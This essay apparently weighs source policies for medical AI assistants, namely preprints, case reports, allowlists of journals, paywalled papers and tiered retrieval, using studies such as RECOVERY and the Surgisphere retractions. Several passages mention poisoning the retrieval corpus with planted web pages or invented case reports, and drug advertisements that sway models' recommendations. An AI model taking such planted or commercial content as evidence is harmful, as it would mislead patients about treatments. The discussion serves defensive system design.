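The journal version came 25 days after the preprint by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020), *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated what would have happened if the team had announced nothing until the journal was ready. About 6,980 people entered UK hospitals with COVID-19 in the month after the announcement, and roughly 5,793 of them could safely take the drug. Of these, 3,476 would have needed oxygen and 927 a ventilator. The trial's reductions in the death rate then give

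lives saved = 3,476 × 4.2% + 927 × 12.3% ≈ 260

This assumes that every hospital started using the drug at once. Knowlson and Torgerson give a more cautious figure of "over 200". They found only trivial differences between the journal paper and the results announced in June.

The example supports using preprints less than it seems to, because doctors didn't have to wait for the preprint either. According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, the UK's chief medical officers recommended the drug four hours after the press release. An assistant restricted to journals would have been a month late, but if it could also read official health advice, it would have had the answer six days before the preprint.

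Most findings don't get a government recommendation on the day they are released. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, followed 1,399 preprints from September 2020. Within two years, journals had published 77% of them, after a median of six months. The delay can be shorter in an emergency. *The academic impact of Open Science* cites a median of two months for preprints on COVID-19 treatments. Much of the wait is for reviewers and editors. *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy* reports a median of 198 days to a final decision after peer review.

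Preprints usually reach the same conclusions as the journal versions an assistant would have to wait for. Janda and colleagues compared 547 clinical preprints with their journal versions and found the same interpretation in 96.2% of pairs. The main result changed direction, or gained or lost statistical significance, in only five pairs. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found a different conclusion in two of 119 trials, although more than half had changed substantially in some other way.

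*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* is less reassuring. It found that 24% of 139 studies changed the conclusion in their abstract. That count includes changes between two versions of the same preprint, and it may include wording changes that Janda's team would have ignored, since they accepted "similar" statements as a match. *An evaluation of the preprints* found that the journal abstract highlighted different results for 42% of 60 preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak, but the authors added results more often than they removed them.

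More seriously, these comparisons mostly leave out preprints that no journal has published. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* reports that only 22.0% of COVID-19 preprints had reached a journal after one year, compared with 32.2% of preprints from 2019. The worst papers are probably overrepresented among the unpublished ones. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* describes two small, biased preprints that wrongly suggested smoking protected people from COVID-19 and got wide media coverage. The 96.2% figure therefore applies to preprints that later passed peer review, and an assistant reading a new preprint can't know whether it will be one of them.

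### Cases that guidelines don't cover

The largest measured benefit of a wider corpus is for unusual patients. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten US physicians and found that surgeons, oncologists and specialists in internal medicine often turn to case reports when guidelines don't cover a patient's case. A case report usually describes one patient, or a handful, with an unusual illness or treatment.

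The team turned such reports into 639 questions, each asking what to do next when the standard options had failed or weren't available. It changed details such as the patient's age and other illnesses so that the questions no longer matched the reports exactly, and physicians checked the questions. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory, and the best specialised medical model scored 42%. When GPT-5.2 was given case reports retrieved from a collection of 53,617, its score rose to as much as 82%.

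A real search would probably help less, because the collection here always contained the report each question was based on. Even when given exactly the right report, the models still made many mistakes. But 26 percentage points is a big gain, and an assistant limited to guidelines would miss out on it.

These reports look like weak evidence by almost any automatic measure. The team chose reports published after 2022 with no more than three citations, as a sign that the problem was still rare. A filter that favours large trials or well-cited papers would rank them as low as a planted case report about one invented patient. But all of them were in PubMed Central, so an allowlist of the journals there would have kept them. A developer can therefore protect rare-disease patients without opening the corpus to the whole web.

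### Other countries and languages

Allowlists built from the big citation databases seem to harm publishers in poorer countries far more than blocklists of predatory journals do, although critics often raise this concern about blocklists. *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* (Khanna, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined 25,671 journals that use the same free publishing software, 79.9% of them in the Global South.

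| List | Share of the 25,671 journals on it |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 1.2% |
| Scopus | 5.7% |
| Cabells blocklist | 1.0% |
| Beall's list | 1.4% |

A developer would lose about one in 100 of these journals by applying Cabells' blocklist, but 94 in 100 by admitting only those in Scopus.

The data are from 2020 and cover all subjects, with more journals in the social sciences than in science and medicine combined. Khanna and colleagues have ties to the project that makes the software, so they have an interest in showing that these journals are important. Blocklists miss many bad journals, so a journal's absence from them doesn't mean it is good. Even so, it is hard to believe that 94% of these journals deserve exclusion.

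PubMed covers African health science journals somewhat better than Scopus or Web of Science. *A Scientometric Analysis of Africa's Health Science Journals* found that PubMed lists 26.2% of 622 such journals, against 15.9% for Scopus and 12.1% for Web of Science. An assistant restricted to PubMed would still miss nearly three-quarters of them. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* (Amboka, Sindi and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1,116 African journals in all fields and found 63.2% in neither Scopus nor Google Scholar's journal rankings, though an ordinary Google Scholar search can still turn up articles from unranked journals.

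Leaving out most African journals could even help an attacker. If the assistant still searches the open web, a planted page about a disease that mainly affects rural Uganda would compete with fewer genuine papers.

Restricting sources by language can matter just as much. The Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* added a Chinese database to its search, and 133 of its 267 studies are in Chinese. An assistant that read only English would have missed about half of these studies. However, *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias*, a study of acupuncture reviews, warns that Chinese-language trials can add many patients but may also be more prone to bias.

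Restricting an assistant to one country's guidelines is simpler and can be sensible. *MedGuideX* (2026), a project that trains models on clinical guidelines, kept only US sources because recommendations vary between countries. But a British patient who used such a model could get US advice that is wrong for the UK.

Searching the web partly corrects for this. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Google's Gemini models on cases where US and international advice differ. Web search raised the models' adherence to the international advice by 4.2 percentage points, but adherence was still much lower than when the models were given the right guideline. For a patient in Leeds, a well-chosen local allowlist would probably be better than either the open web or an American allowlist.

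### Papers behind paywalls

An assistant that is allowed to use a journal may still be unable to read its full articles. *What you see is all there is*, a blog post by a psychologist, argues that AI tools mostly read open-access papers and miss stronger ones that need a subscription. The post offers no measurements, but the problem is plausible. Elicit uses only the title and abstract when it can't get the full text. Predatory journals earn their money from authors, so they have an incentive to make their articles free. An assistant might therefore read all of an eight-page predatory article but only the 250-word abstract of a good trial.

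The post goes too far in suggesting that open-access science has lower quality control on average, at least if a developer takes this as a reason to distrust free papers. Khanna and colleagues estimate that 84.2% of the journals in their study charge neither authors nor readers, so those journals earn no fee by accepting a bad paper.

An allowlist removes weak free papers, but it doesn't give an assistant access to strong papers behind paywalls, for which a developer usually needs a licence. In 2025, OpenEvidence made agreements with the publishers of *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network journals. These deals give doctors answers based on full articles from respected journals, but a small company or a public hospital in a poor country may not be able to get the same terms. Such deals could also skew the answers, because an assistant with the full text of one leading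 journal and only the abstracts of another may rely more on the first even if its research is no better.

Readers can't always tell what a deal covers, either. *What you see is all there is* mentions an agreement between the publisher Taylor & Francis and Microsoft, and notes that with many such deals it is unclear whether the AI company may use the papers only for training or also to answer questions.

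### When trusted sources fail

In May 2020, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* each published a study based on hospital records that Surgisphere, a small US company, said it had collected. The *Lancet* paper covered about 96,000 patients and linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers then found implausible numbers, Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers its data, and both journals retracted the papers on 4 June.

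Any reasonable allowlist would have let both papers in, and many quality checks would have passed them. A system that gave more weight to larger studies would have ranked the *Lancet* paper near the top. Comparing it with better evidence might not have exposed it either, because it was right that hydroxychloroquine didn't help, even though nobody could show that its data were real. The RECOVERY team announced its own negative result for the drug the day after the retractions, according to the dates in *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*.

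The *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine was retracted after 13 days, while *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the article that cited bixonimania. Thousands of researchers were reading about hydroxychloroquine when the *Lancet* paper appeared, but hardly anyone was checking papers on dark circles under the eyes. A famous journal may therefore protect readers partly by attracting people who look for mistakes after publication.

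A much more common failure is retrieving a sound document that doesn't help. Anyone's allowlist would include most of the corpus that Kim and colleagues used in their 2025 evaluation, yet fewer than a quarter of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for exam-style questions only 15% were. On average, the passages retrieved for a question together supported only a third of the statements that a correct answer needed.

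The models then made poor use of the passages they were given. GPT-4o picked up only about half of the relevant ones, and Llama's factual accuracy was over 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. The team's filtering and query rewriting raised GPT-4o's scores by 3.4% and 6.6% on two difficult sets of questions. Bergamaschi and colleagues saw a related problem in newer models, where Gemini did better with a condensed excerpt from a guideline than with the complete text. Adding more trusted material can therefore make an answer worse.

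### Open web, allowlist or tiers

A developer could let an assistant search the open web, limit it to a strict allowlist, or use tiers. A tiered assistant searches trusted sources first, turns to weaker ones only when it needs them, and labels them for the user.

We can compare these policies by how many answers bad documents could spoil before searching more widely stopped being worthwhile. The gains below come from Bergamaschi et al. and Lee et al.

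| Kind of question | What the model gained | Gain | Spoiled answers that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinical care | Web search | 0.8 points | 1 in 125 |
| Recently updated guidance | Web search | 4.6 points | 1 in 22 |
| Rare or off-guideline cases | A library of case reports | 26 points | About 1 in 4 |

These numbers are rough. The two studies used different models and tests, and the last row compares a library with the model's memory, so it isn't evidence for the open web. The web search figures already include any harm from bad pages found during the test. Answers in that test were scored against *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work, so a model got no credit for useful information outside it. Counting answers also treats all errors as equal, though a seller's lie about a drug can do much more harm than a missing answer. Still, the differences are big enough to suggest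 that one policy won't suit every question.

| Policy | Common disease | Rare disease | New outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Adds little to good guidelines | Finds case reports and patient groups, but a few planted pages can dominate | Finds new results and new rumours at the same time |
| Strict allowlist | Works well if it suits the user's country | Often has no answer if it contains only guidelines | Slow, unless it includes health agencies |
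| Tiers with labels | Seldom needs the weaker sources | Can add case reports and say how few patients they cover | Can give official advice first, then preprints marked as unreviewed |

Any allowlist reflects its makers' judgement about which research counts, and so far they have left out most journals from poorer countries. Someone with a very rare disease may also learn more from 50 other patients than from a guideline that doesn't mention it. For common diseases, searching the open web is less dangerous than it sounds because genuine pages greatly outnumber planted ones, but it also helps least there.

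A strict allowlist is the only one of the three policies that keeps out a supplement seller's website altogether. It also makes errors easier to investigate, because the corpus is finite and somebody is responsible for each document. Its supporters can fairly say that "I don't know" is a better answer than a false one. That works for a doctor, who can look elsewhere or call a colleague, but a worried patient may turn to a less careful chatbot.

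Ranking sources in tiers keeps most of the coverage and would have worked well for dexamethasone. But an assistant turns to the lower tiers when the trusted ones have nothing, as in a data void. If someone asks about a newly launched herbal extract that no guideline covers, the assistant falls back on the seller's three pages. The main protection left is the label on those pages, and labels aren't very strong protection, since even clearly labelled drug advertisements swayed models' recommendations.

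A stricter rule would help by letting the assistant use weak sources to tell users what people are claiming, but not to recommend a treatment or call it safe. If a user asked about the extract, the assistant would say that the only pages it found come from the company selling it, and that it has no independent evidence about the extract's effects on the liver. For a new outbreak, it could describe a preprint as unreviewed and check each week for a journal version or a withdrawal.

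For an assistant that serves the public, tiers with that rule are probably the best of the three. It should answer questions about doses and drug interactions, such as whether someone can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, using only the allowlist, because good references already cover them and a wrong answer can hurt someone quickly.
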